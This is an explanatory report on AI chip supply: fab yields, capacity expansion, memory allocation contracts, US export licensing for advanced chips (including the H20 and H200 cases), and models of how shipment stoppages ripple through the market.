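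New production lines have a lower yield, the share of output that works, than mature ones. Engineers raise it by finding and removing causes of defects one at a time. Higher yield adds supply without a new factory. If a line's yield rises from 60 to 80 percent, it produces a third more good dies from the same wafers. Stacking memory lowers yield further because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has a 98 percent chance of being attached correctly, 78 percent of 12-layer stacks work (0.98¹²), compared with 85 percent of 8-layer stacks. At 99 percent per layer, the figures are 89 and 92 percent. SK Hynix said in October 2026 that its HBM4 yield had beaten its plan and that it had raised the target.

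Customers must also qualify a new source by testing samples for performance and reliability before placing large orders. Changing the manufacturer of a processor takes even longer, because engineers have to adapt the design to another company's process and make test chips. TSMC's customers now begin working with it at least two to three years before production. A designer that can't get enough capacity at TSMC therefore can't quickly move the same chip to Samsung or Intel.

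Suppliers also hold back because they fear overbuilding. A half-empty fab costs nearly as much to own as a full one, and the memory industry has a long history of booms ending in gluts. In January 2026, TSMC planned to spend $52–56 billion that year. Wei said that month that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, since careless spending on that scale would be a disaster for the company. By July, TSMC had raised the plan to $60–64 billion, partly because demand had grown and partly because equipment had become more expensive.

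TSMC discounts its customers' forecasts and checks how far their data centers have progressed, so that its chips don't end up in storage. Wei told analysts that each customer tells him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". If five cloud companies each plan to win 30 percent of a market, their combined orders would supply 150 percent of it. This caution is sensible for TSMC, but supply falls short if the customers turn out to be right.

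SK Hynix reduces the same risk by building in stages. It is bringing forward the construction of factory shells, but will open the clean rooms (dust-free production halls) in phases and move in machines as demand requires. A finished shell shortens a later expansion by years and costs far less than a fully equipped factory. The company also warned that more factories don't bring a proportional increase in supply, because advanced memory needs more production steps, and making circuits finer no longer adds as much capacity per wafer as it used to.

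TSMC can add capacity faster within its existing fabs. It is converting machines from 5-nanometer to 3-nanometer production, shifting work between generations of equipment, and getting more wafers out of the fabs. Because these steps are limited to buildings it already has, they can relieve a shortage but are unlikely to end one as large as Wei described.

### New plants in Arizona, Korea and Japan

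The table gives the dates companies have announced. The TSMC and SK Hynix dates come from each company's October 2026 call. MarketBeat (2025) reported the date for Micron's Idaho plant, and Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) gives the one for Singapore.

| Plant | Product | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X, Cheongju, South Korea | HBM | full capacity by end of 2026 |
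| TSMC, Tainan, Taiwan | 3-nanometer wafers | volume production in first half of 2027 |
| Micron, Idaho | memory wafers | first output in mid-2027 |
| TSMC second fab, Arizona | 3-nanometer wafers | volume production in third quarter of 2027 |
| SK Hynix first fab, Yongin, South Korea | memory | start-up in 2027 |
| Micron, Singapore | HBM assembly and testing | from 2027 |
| TSMC, Tainan, Taiwan (further fab) | 3-nanometer wafers | volume production in first half of 2028 |
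| TSMC second fab, Japan | 3-nanometer wafers | volume production in 2028 |

Of these plants, only M15X in Korea can add much to supply before mid-2027, and it makes what is probably the scarcest input. The Arizona fab's first wafers will take months to process and then need packaging, so few of its chips are likely to be running in data centers before 2028. Japan will add supply even later.

The Arizona and Japanese fabs add processor dies but no packaging capacity. TSMC was still applying for permits for its first Arizona packaging plant in January 2026. Until such a plant opens, most dies made in Arizona will probably have to cross the Pacific to be packaged into finished AI chips, so an interruption in Taiwan would stop those chips too.

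TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, but Taiwan will remain the center of its production. It plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next several years, and five or six abroad. More production in Arizona would protect buyers from an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan, but it would not protect foreign buyers from a US freeze on export approvals, since US export law applies to anything that leaves the country.

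### Who is served first

When supply is short, the supplier has to allocate it, or decide which buyers get how much. Buyers try to secure their share in advance. With a purchase commitment, a buyer promises to take a certain quantity at an agreed price or within a price range. A take-or-pay contract obliges the buyer to pay even if it no longer wants the goods. With a prepayment or deposit, the buyer pays part of the price before delivery, which helps finance new capacity and makes its promise more credible.

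Memory companies now use all of these. Micron had signed 26 take-or-pay agreements by the end of September 2026, with about $150 billion of sales still to be delivered under its contracts, according to 鲍's *美光电话会*. Customers had backed their agreements with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits. Micron had commitments for more than 75 percent of its 2027 output, and some agreements ran to 2031. Its agreements covered a much shorter period in December 2025, when it announced that it had agreed prices and volumes for its 2026 HBM.

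SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 large customers, usually for five years and with deposits. The signed agreements cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Its statement that its memory is effectively sold out through 2029 also depends on orders that customers are still negotiating. 박 (2026) reported in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판* that the company intends to keep the uncontracted part flexible to respond to the market. A buyer without an agreement may therefore still get memory, but it will have to compete for it at market prices at the time.

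TSMC says that it doesn't "play favorites" among its customers, but Nvidia and Apple take most of its advanced fabrication and packaging capacity, according to Chen, and Amazon has recently gained a larger share of 3-nanometer production. This can happen even if TSMC applies the same rules to everyone, because customers that place large orders years ahead will end up with most of the capacity. Cloud companies also ask TSMC directly for capacity to make the chips they plan to buy from designers such as Nvidia.

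The effect is visible further down the chain. Lee (2026) reported in *General-purpose server demand exceeds expectations; component shortages expected to normalize in 3Q26* that shortages held up deliveries of general-purpose servers in the second quarter of 2026, while buyers of AI servers had secured their components in advance. Some companies won't admit to a shortage because they fear that a supplier who learns they are missing one part will send its own parts to a competitor that can use them immediately.

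A small cloud provider can't pay billions of dollars in deposits or forecast its needs for 2029, so it depends on whatever Nvidia and the server makers have left after serving larger customers. If it loses its place in the queue, it can't easily buy the same hardware elsewhere. Nvidia faces a different risk, because a blocked sale doesn't cancel its advance commitments to suppliers.

### How long the shortage may last

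In early December 2026, Rock Hsu, president of Kinpo, the Taiwanese group that oversees the server maker Compal, predicted that demand for AI servers would exceed supply for another one to two years. EconoTimes' *Kinpo President Rock Hsu Sees AI Server Shortfall* (2026) reports that he expects the shortfall despite new production in Taiwan, Vietnam and the United States. Chip companies expect a longer shortage. Micron says that memory will be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and that it can't see when supply will catch up. SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. Wei thinks demand for TSMC's chips will stay strong until about 2029 or 2030, but he doesn't rule out a dip before then.

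All of these people sell the goods they describe as scarce, and investors have been less confident. The PHLX index of chip stocks fell by a quarter in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors doubted whether AI spending would earn an adequate return and whether companies could keep financing it. They also worried that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. There are also some signs of weaker demand in the supply chain. EconoTimes found that a few Chinese cloud companies had reduced certain memory orders, although North American demand was keeping the market tight.

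A fall in share prices doesn't by itself make more chips available. Share prices depend on profits expected over many years, while the supply for 2027 depends mainly on existing factories and signed contracts. The fall matters more if it makes borrowing harder for the companies that pay for data centers. Smaller cloud providers would probably cut their orders first. Larger ones would be slower to follow because they have cash and take-or-pay contracts.

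Hsu's forecast is therefore easier to defend than SK Hynix's. Most of the new plants will add little before the second half of 2027, and much of the memory they will compete with is already promised to customers. Forecasts for 2029 and 2030 depend on spending that cloud companies have yet to approve. Several of the new plants will be near full output by then, and if demand has weakened, the memory industry could move quickly from shortage to surplus, as it has before.

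## Export approvals and the different ways they can stop

A buyer at the front of the queue may still not get its chips, because the seller often needs an export license before it can deliver. For advanced AI chips, the license usually comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department. The seller can need a BIS license even when TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, a Taiwanese company builds it into a server and the buyer is in Asia. Interruptions in these approvals differ in who can end them and in what the seller can do with the chips meanwhile, though news reports tend to call any of them a "halt" or a "ban".

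### Why US law applies to a chip from Taiwan

BIS sets its controls in the Export Administration Regulations, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations apply to goods leaving the United States, to American goods anywhere in the world, and to some foreign goods that have never been in the country. They also cover shipments between two foreign countries, such as a rack sent from Taiwan to Malaysia.

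The controls on AI chips began in October 2022, and BIS revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They define chips mainly by a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

BIS uses a chip's highest TPP across the number formats it supports. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). Because TPP multiplies operations by their bit length, a chip doesn't score higher by doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

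A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most strictly controlled class. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls into that class if its performance per square millimeter of silicon is high enough. Without that second test, a buyer could get around the limit by combining many small chips. Some slower chips fall into a second controlled class.

The foreign direct product rule applies these controls to a chip from TSMC when three conditions are met. The chip must meet the performance thresholds. Its maker must have used certain American technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment derives from them. The chip must also be going to a country or company that the rule covers. Advanced fabs all depend on American machines or design software, so whether a fast chip needs a license usually depends on its destination and buyer. BIS widened the rule in *Foreign-Produced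 Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) and began to control HBM as a product in its own right.

US law can also affect a chip before it leaves the factory. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS required fabs and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced processors are controlled AI chips unless the companies can show otherwise. One way to show this is to work with a chip designer or packaging company that BIS has approved, as a later Federal Register notice (2026) explains.

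### Where the buyer's parent company is based

Since November 17, 2023, sellers have needed a license to supply advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This applies wherever the company's data center is.

For about a year it was unclear whether the headquarters test still applied. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* describes as a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into three tiers. The rule moved the test to a different part of the regulations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but did not replace it. Some sellers then asked whether the test had lapsed too.

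BIS responded on May 31, 2026, two days after an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) said that the license requirement had applied all along because it predated the Diffusion Rule. In June, *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance also covered servers and other products containing the chips. Trump administration officials disagreed about whether their policy had left a gap, according to a Bloomberg report that Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) summarizes.

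Under this test, whether a machine needs a license can depend on who owns the buyer. In the summer of 2026, a rack of Nvidia's newest chips for a Malaysian-owned cloud company in Malaysia needed no US license in practice, because BIS was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule's requirement for that destination. The same rack for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia did need one. BIS formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 through a new rule on remote access to chips, according to its website.

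### One application, step by step

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H200s to a cloud company in China. It files an application through BIS's electronic system, naming the product, the quantity, the buyer, the other companies that will handle the goods, and the intended use. BIS must settle the application or refer it to the President within 90 days of registering it. The regulation *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* divides that time as follows.

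| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application, then decides it or refers it to other departments | 9 | 9 |
| The Departments of Defense, Energy and State recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department that objects may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
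| A department that objects may appeal | 5 | 74 |
| The Export Administration Review Board, under the Commerce Secretary, decides | 11 | 85 |
| A department that objects may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

Most applications need only the first two steps. If a department gives no recommendation within its 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection. But if BIS itself gives no answer after 90 days, the applicant still has no license. Suing is difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts licensing decisions from the usual court review of government agencies. The regulation sets no deadline for the President.

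An application can lawfully take much longer than 90 days because the clock stops while BIS waits for information from the applicant. It also stops while officials check the foreign buyer or seek assurances from the buyer's government, and whenever the applicant agrees to a delay.

If BIS approves the sale, it often adds conditions. The license covers only the goods, companies and use in the application, and it is void from the start if the applicant made a false statement to get it. If BIS intends to deny the application, it must normally give its reasons and describe any changes that might lead it to reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to reply. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final after 45 days, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal.

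BIS can also return an application without approving or denying it, for instance because essential information is missing. The seller can file again, but the review starts over. BIS approved 85 percent of applications in fiscal 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, and denied only 2 percent, according to JCtrans' *U.S. Export Licensing Backlog Delays AI Chip and High-Tech Equipment Shipments*. Most of the remaining 13 percent were probably returned without action, so counting only denials would miss most of the unsuccessful applications.

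### How long a license takes

BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025 and 60 days in 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. The average in fiscal 2023 was 38 days. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, a year with a 43-day government shutdown.

In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, compared 62 days with 38 and blamed the increase on the agency's current leaders and the loss of staff. The 2024 figure weakens her argument, because most of the increase in the official average came before those leaders took office.

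Chip companies report longer waits. Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licenses to sell chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain, Transport Topics reported. Early in 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 exporters, most of them large semiconductor companies. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reports that 56 percent of respondents said they waited more than 180 days on average, and a third said more than 300. The median was 210 days for companies that named China as a main market and 135 days for the others. Some applications have been pending for one to two years, according to the US-China Business Council (2026).

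The CSIS sample is small, and companies with bad experiences had more reason to answer. But the official average is also flawed, because it covers only the applications that BIS has finished. Suppose BIS receives 100 applications, decides 90 in 30 days each, and leaves the other 10 untouched for a year. The average for that year is 30 days. If BIS then decides the last 10, they appear in the next year's average, after the delay has ended. An agency can therefore stop approving one kind of export while its published processing time barely changes.

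### Six kinds of stoppage

| Stoppage | Who decides | End date | What the seller can do with the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| New license requirement | BIS, by a public rule or a letter to one company | Usually none | Apply for a license, or sell to buyers the requirement doesn't cover |
| Presumption of denial | BIS, as a review policy | None until BIS changes the policy | Apply with little hope, or sell elsewhere |
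| Approval freeze | BIS's leaders or the White House, often without an announcement | Rarely one that the seller knows | Store it and wait, or sell it where no license is needed |
| Re-review | BIS, or the seller itself | When the check on that order is complete | Keep it for the original buyer, or release it to another |
| Revocation | BIS | None; the seller needs a new license | Stop deliveries under the license, then reapply or sell elsewhere |
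| Shipment hold | The company | Whenever the company chooses | Anything the law allows, including resuming deliveries |

A new license requirement changes the law, so that a sale that previously needed no permission now does. BIS can also remove a requirement, as it did for some chip exports to the United Arab Emirates in July 2026. A presumption of denial applies where a license is already required, and means that BIS will refuse the application unless the applicant persuades it to approve.

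In an approval freeze, BIS accepts applications but neither grants nor refuses them, while the law and the review policy stay the same. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) described a freeze in February 2025, when BIS put applications on hold and hoped that processing would recover as political appointees arrived. Several exporters in the CSIS survey suspected another, in which applications to export to China had passed every earlier step and were waiting for BIS's leaders to settle their policy. A freeze can be worse for the seller than a denial, because BIS has to explain a denial and allow an appeal, while a company waiting in a freeze has no decision to appeal.

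Exporters often can't tell whether an agency is slow or has frozen approvals. If BIS has too few staff, all kinds of applications should slow down, though it will still decide some each week. If its leaders have ordered a freeze, approvals for one country or product should stop while others continue. The longer waits for China could reflect a freeze, but as CSIS acknowledges, they could also reflect a more careful review of riskier sales.

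A re-review is a second check of a sale that had already passed. The May 2026 guidance gave sellers a reason to start one themselves. According to Tech Times, distributors and cloud companies that had dealt with Chinese subsidiaries in Asia could be liable for unlicensed sales as far back as November 2023. A new order from the same customer would then have to wait while lawyers traced who owned the customer.

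BIS may revoke any license, in whole or in part, without notice, though it sometimes gives notice. In September 2025, for example, it announced that in 120 days it would end a standing permission that let some foreign-owned fabs in China receive American equipment without individual licenses.

A shipment hold has no legal force, but it stops deliveries just as completely. It is also the hardest kind of stop to interpret from outside, because the company may doubt a customer, expect a new rule, or be responding to an official's private request. The company can end a hold with an internal email, whereas changing a license requirement takes action by BIS.

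### The H20: a new requirement, then a wait

Nvidia's sales to China went through several of these stoppages in less than two years. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip for China, with a TPP just low enough to avoid the controls. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a license for the "indefinite future". It based the new limit on how fast a chip exchanged data with its memory and with other chips, and the H20 was still fast at both.

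Nvidia could no longer deliver chips it had already built, and it had promised to buy parts for more. It took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments in the quarter that ended that month. It had expected to lose up to $5.5 billion, but it could reuse some of the materials. In the next quarter it sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China. The license requirement didn't apply to that sale, but few buyers elsewhere wanted a chip with deliberately limited computing power.

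In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had assured it that licenses would come. Weeks later BIS still hadn't issued any, and one US official described the licensing backlog as the longest in more than 30 years, according to JCtrans. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export* linked the delay to staff cuts and poor communication. Sales required licenses, and by this stage they were stuck because applications weren't moving. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had publicly said the sales could go ahead, but a seller can't rely on a promise of approval until the license arrives.

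BIS did later grant licenses, as TrendForce noted, but Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the requirement began. Nvidia blamed the lack of large orders on geopolitical issues and stronger Chinese competition. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia that July over alleged security risks in the H20, and by the time Washington was ready to approve sales, the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying it.

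### The H200 opening

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved customers in China if the United States received 25 percent of the sales. BIS changed its licensing policy to match on January 15, 2026, with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a license, but BIS reviews applications case by case instead of presuming denial if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips are far too fast.

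Case-by-case review came with many conditions. The seller had to certify that exports to China would not delay orders from American customers or take fab capacity from chips for the United States. Its total exports of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what it had shipped for use in the United States. The buyer had to screen its cloud customers and could not let military users access the chips remotely. An American laboratory with no stake in the sale had to test samples from every shipment on US soil.

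Because the new policy covered only exports from the United States, H200s made in TSMC's factories in Taiwan had to pass through the United States on their way to China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US government collected its 25 percent as a tariff when the chips entered the country. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips going straight from Taiwan to China and for Chinese companies' data centers in other countries. A Chinese company could therefore hope to get H200s for a site in Shanghai, but had almost no chance of a license for the same chips in Malaysia.

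From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to sell 3,444,160 AI chips to China and BIS approved 879,868, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), which covers records that Congress published in November 2026. The approvals came from 21 applications. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives the same totals in rounded form. In one application, filed on December 19, 2025, Nvidia asked to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent. BIS approved 150,000 chips in total for Tencent and its subsidiaries. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) also lists 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

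Politicians and analysts disagreed about whether BIS had been strict. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said BIS seemed to have approved the licenses "with little scrutiny". Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, pointed out that BIS had approved only about one chip in four. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports both comments.

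The approval rate can't settle the question, because the cap on exports may explain part of it. To export 3.44 million chips under the 50 percent cap, Nvidia and AMD would have had to ship nearly 6.9 million of the same models to American customers first. Even the approved number required about 1.76 million U.S. shipments. An applicant that asks for far more than the cap allows can expect a partial approval, no matter how closely BIS looks at the buyer.

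According to the committee, every application listed the risk of diversion (the chips ending up with a forbidden user) as "low". Yet some of Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast called fake. The New York Times had found their offices empty. It is not clear that BIS approved any sales to them.

### Approval, shipment and use

BIS's May 11, 2026 summary of the licenses marks the approved ones "Approved, not shipped". J News Network reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were "very few". The approvals had added little computing power in China many months after Trump's announcement.

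By then the main obstacle was again China, which restricted imports of the H200 because it wanted its companies to rely less on American technology. In early November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter mainland China. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

Nvidia then stopped as well. On November 17, 2026, Colette Kress, its finance chief and interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China. She said it had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter that ended on October 25. She gave no reason for stopping and didn't say whether the decision was permanent.

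Nvidia's forecasts alone would not have shown either the sales or the halt. Its August outlook excluded data-center chips for China, but Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter that outlook covered. The next outlook excluded them too, so only Kress's explicit statement established that deliveries had ended.

Her statement describes a shipment hold. Nvidia said it had stopped shipping "despite receiving some licenses", which suggests that BIS had not revoked them. Political pressure may have influenced Nvidia's decision, since Congress was investigating chip sales to China and BIS had announced its new rule on remote access the day before. A new round of approvals in Washington would not by itself restart deliveries, because Nvidia would also have to decide to ship and Beijing would have to let the chips in.

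Assuming a price of $25,000 each, $2.4 billion in revenue means Nvidia sold roughly 96,000 H200s, about 11 percent of the number that BIS had approved for Nvidia and AMD together. Reuters had previously counted ten Chinese companies with approval to buy. If each had obtained 10,000 chips, the total would have been 100,000, which is close to that estimate.

The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are harder to explain. If they accounted for all the revenue, Nvidia would have sold them for only $4,000 each, far below any plausible price. Nvidia may have recorded those sales in other quarters or not recorded them yet. The estimate may also be too high, or some of the chips may have reached Hong Kong outside the licensing program.

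A delivered chip may not be in use either. The H200s in Hong Kong had been exported but were sitting in a warehouse, and no public figures show how many of the licensed H200s are running in data centers. Chips can also stay in use after shipments stop. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS allowed legitimate data-center operators to keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice, even though new deliveries to the same companies needed a license.

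Mixing up these events can distort policy debates. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said that companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies had received more than 30 percent of the AI chips sent to China, according to Inquisitr. The four listed companies that the committee named account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent, but the records don't show who received the chips. The Pentagon also added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses.

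## How a stoppage spreads through the market

When a government stops approving shipments to a country, the racks meant for that country still exist, the seller still has to pay for their parts, and other customers are waiting to buy racks. If the seller can send the racks elsewhere, the freeze mostly changes who gets compute. But if the freeze closes a plant or a route that most of the world's racks pass through, nearly everyone gets less.

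### Five channels

Suppose again that approvals for Malaysia stop while the racks bound for there, on which the Brazilian laboratory has reserved time, are in Taiwan. The stoppage affects buyers downstream, suppliers upstream, rival buyers, and, through lenders and expectations, companies that no rule mentions.

The Malaysian cloud provider keeps paying for its building, power contract and technicians while the hall stands empty. It can't hand over the capacity it promised, so the laboratory postpones its training run or rents elsewhere, which raises prices for other customers. Unlike a steel mill that runs out of ore, the laboratory can keep operating because the chips already in use still run, but its compute stops growing.

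Stock and unpaid bills build up at companies upstream of the buyer. A server maker often has to pay for processors, memory and cooling equipment before its own customer pays for the finished rack. If a rack costs $4 million to build (an assumed figure), 50 racks in a warehouse tie up $200 million. A large manufacturer can borrow that much, but a smaller one pays its suppliers late and then cuts its orders for cables and pumps, which hurts firms that sell nothing under export control. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) models this process and concludes that one industry's failure to produce can set off a cascade of defaults, because prices and quantities adjust too slowly to prevent it.

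Other buyers at the same level of the supply chain gain. The seller postpones the Malaysian order, finds a customer that may lawfully receive the racks, adapts them to the new site and ships them. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, describe a similar sequence for scarce goods in general. Contracts at first keep goods from moving to the buyers who value them most, and later prices adjust and redirect them. For AI chips, the second step may differ because the racks may go to the next customer in the queue, regardless of how it would use them.

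A short delay can end a data center project if it causes lenders to pull out. A bank that finances a data center expects rent from the server racks to repay the loan, so it stops lending once it doubts that the racks will arrive. The provider then can't pay its builder, and the project may have failed by the time approvals resume. The Financial Times reported that banks had halted some lending a week after the US rule of November 2026 took effect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026).

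A stoppage spreads fastest through expectations, because buyers and sellers react before any delivery fails. Buyers who fear a shortage order earlier or order more than they need. Sellers who don't know what a rule covers hold back shipments that may be lawful. This caution can be rational, since a seller that would earn $1 million on a shipment but risks a $100 million penalty should hold it if there is more than a 1 percent chance that it needs a license and lacks one. Poor information adds to the caution. Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026) noted that one executive told the Financial Times there was no guidance on how to apply for the new licenses, and that it was unclear whether Nvidia's hold on servers for Southeast Asia was temporary.

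### A destination closes for eight weeks

In a simple model, the effects of a stoppage depend heavily on where it falls. Suppose the world produces 100 racks a week and 15 of them normally go to one group of countries. If approvals for those countries stop for eight weeks, 15 × 8 = 120 racks are affected.

If sellers can reroute all 120 racks, buyers elsewhere receive 100 a week instead of 85, a gain of about 18 percent (15 ÷ 85). The world installs 800 racks over the eight weeks, the same number as without the freeze, but the blocked countries' entire share goes to other buyers.

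If sellers can reroute only 60 percent of the blocked racks, they find new buyers for nine of the 15 each week and put the other six into storage. Buyers elsewhere then receive about 11 percent more racks than before. After eight weeks, 48 racks stand idle, and buyers worldwide have installed 752 instead of 800.

Several things can keep a rack from going to another customer. Its cooling and network connections may be built for the original site, or the original customer may already own it. The next customer may lack power or also need a license. The seller may also keep the rack for the customer who ordered it if it expects approvals to resume next week, and it may make the same decision the week after. A freeze with no announced end could therefore leave more hardware idle in its first weeks than a permanent ban, which gives the seller no reason to wait.

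When approvals return, the 48 stored racks can ship at once, but the blocked countries are still 72 short. They get those back only if buyers elsewhere, who received racks early, order fewer later. Those buyers probably won't order fewer if customers want everything the factories can make, so the eight-week stoppage would leave a lasting gap.

Rerouting also depends on other buyers wanting the racks, which was reasonable to assume in the tight market of late 2026. In a glut, buyers elsewhere would already have enough, so sellers would cut production, and a block on one destination would reduce the total supplied worldwide.

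### An assembly plant closes for eight weeks

Suppose instead that 70 of the 100 racks go through one assembly node, either a single plant or a cluster of plants in one country, and that it stops for eight weeks. The backlog is 70 × 8 = 560 racks. The other assemblers still deliver 30 a week, so buyers as a group receive 70 percent less than usual. Rerouting finished racks doesn't help, because there are too few of them.

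The recovery takes far longer than the stoppage. If the node has 10 percent spare capacity, it can build 77 racks a week after it restarts. New orders take up 70 of those, so the backlog of 560 racks shrinks by seven a week and takes 80 weeks to clear.

The same calculation gives a general rule. Let *q* be the number of racks the node normally handles each week, *T* the length of the stoppage in weeks, and *s* the spare capacity as a share of normal output:

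backlog = q × T

backlog cleared each week = q × s

catch-up time = (q × T) ÷ (q × s) = T ÷ s

The size of the node determines how many racks are late but not how long the recovery takes, because *q* cancels out. An eight-week stoppage takes 160 weeks to make up with 5 percent spare capacity and 16 weeks with 50 percent.

The rule assumes that customers keep ordering at the old rate and cancel nothing. If they cancel some orders, the backlog clears sooner. If orders grow by 10 percent, they use up the spare capacity and the backlog never clears. The rule also assumes that the node restarts at full speed and stays there throughout the recovery, and that no other plant makes up any of the lost output. If the other assemblers also have 10 percent spare capacity, they can build three extra racks a week during the stoppage, which cuts the backlog to 536 racks. The whole industry can then clear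 10 racks a week, so recovery takes about 54 weeks instead of 80.

The assumption most likely to fail is that suppliers keep making parts throughout the stoppage and that somebody pays for them and stores them. This matters a great deal while memory is the binding constraint, because the assembly plant can later work through any stacks made during the stoppage, but that output is lost if memory makers stop because their customers can't take delivery. A stage that was already running at full capacity (*s* = 0) can't make up lost weeks until new factories open. A stage with plenty of spare capacity recovers quickly. The server makers in the earlier bottleneck example had 67 percent spare, so they would make up an eight-week stoppage in 12 weeks.

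If the plant fills orders in sequence, a customer who orders on the day it restarts waits about seven weeks longer than usual (560 ÷ 77), and the extra wait for later orders shrinks slowly to zero over the 80-week recovery. Customers lose about 2,240 rack-weeks of use (one rack missing for one week) during the stoppage and another 22,400 during the recovery, so about 91% of the loss comes after the plant reopens.

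| | Destination closed, all racks rerouted | Destination closed, 60% rerouted | Assembly node closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks affected each week | 15 | 15 | 70 |
| Racks installed worldwide in eight weeks (normally 800) | 800 | 752 | 240 |
| Average change for buyers outside the closed destination | +18% | +11% | −70% |
| Racks behind schedule worldwide at the end | 0 | 48 | 560 |
| Rack-weeks lost worldwide | 0 | about 190 | about 24,600 |
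| World catch-up time after the stoppage | none | as long as it takes to ship 48 racks | 80 weeks |

The assembly stoppage affects less than five times as many racks a week as closing the destination does, but the world loses more than a hundred times as much use, even when sellers can't reroute all the racks meant for the closed destination.

### When a destination is also a workshop

Export rules usually name destinations, and blocking shipments to one destination mainly redistributes chips to other buyers. But some countries both use AI chips and build them into servers for others. A freeze on exports to such a country can cut the total supply if most buyers get their servers through it.

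A country might receive enough chips for 40 server racks a week, with 10 racks going to its own data centers and 30 exported by its server factories. A freeze on chips entering that country stops all 40, even though the government that ordered it may have been worried only about the 10. Unless licenses exempt the factories, or plants elsewhere have room to build the racks, buyers in other countries lose 30 racks a week. Judging the effect of a freeze therefore requires knowing how many of the blocked chips were meant for buyers in other countries and how many of those could take another route. Published trade figures rarely show either amount.

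Tighter credit can have the same effect without any factory closing. Rerouting works only if other buyers can pay for the extra racks. If a freeze in one region makes banks less willing to lend to small cloud providers everywhere, some of the buyers who would have taken the surplus will drop out, and more racks will stay in storage.

### Why a small input can have a large effect

For decades economists had a simple answer to how much one industry's trouble costs the whole economy. Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, in an efficient economy, it depends only on the industry's sales:

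percentage change in output ≈ λ × percentage change in the industry's productivity

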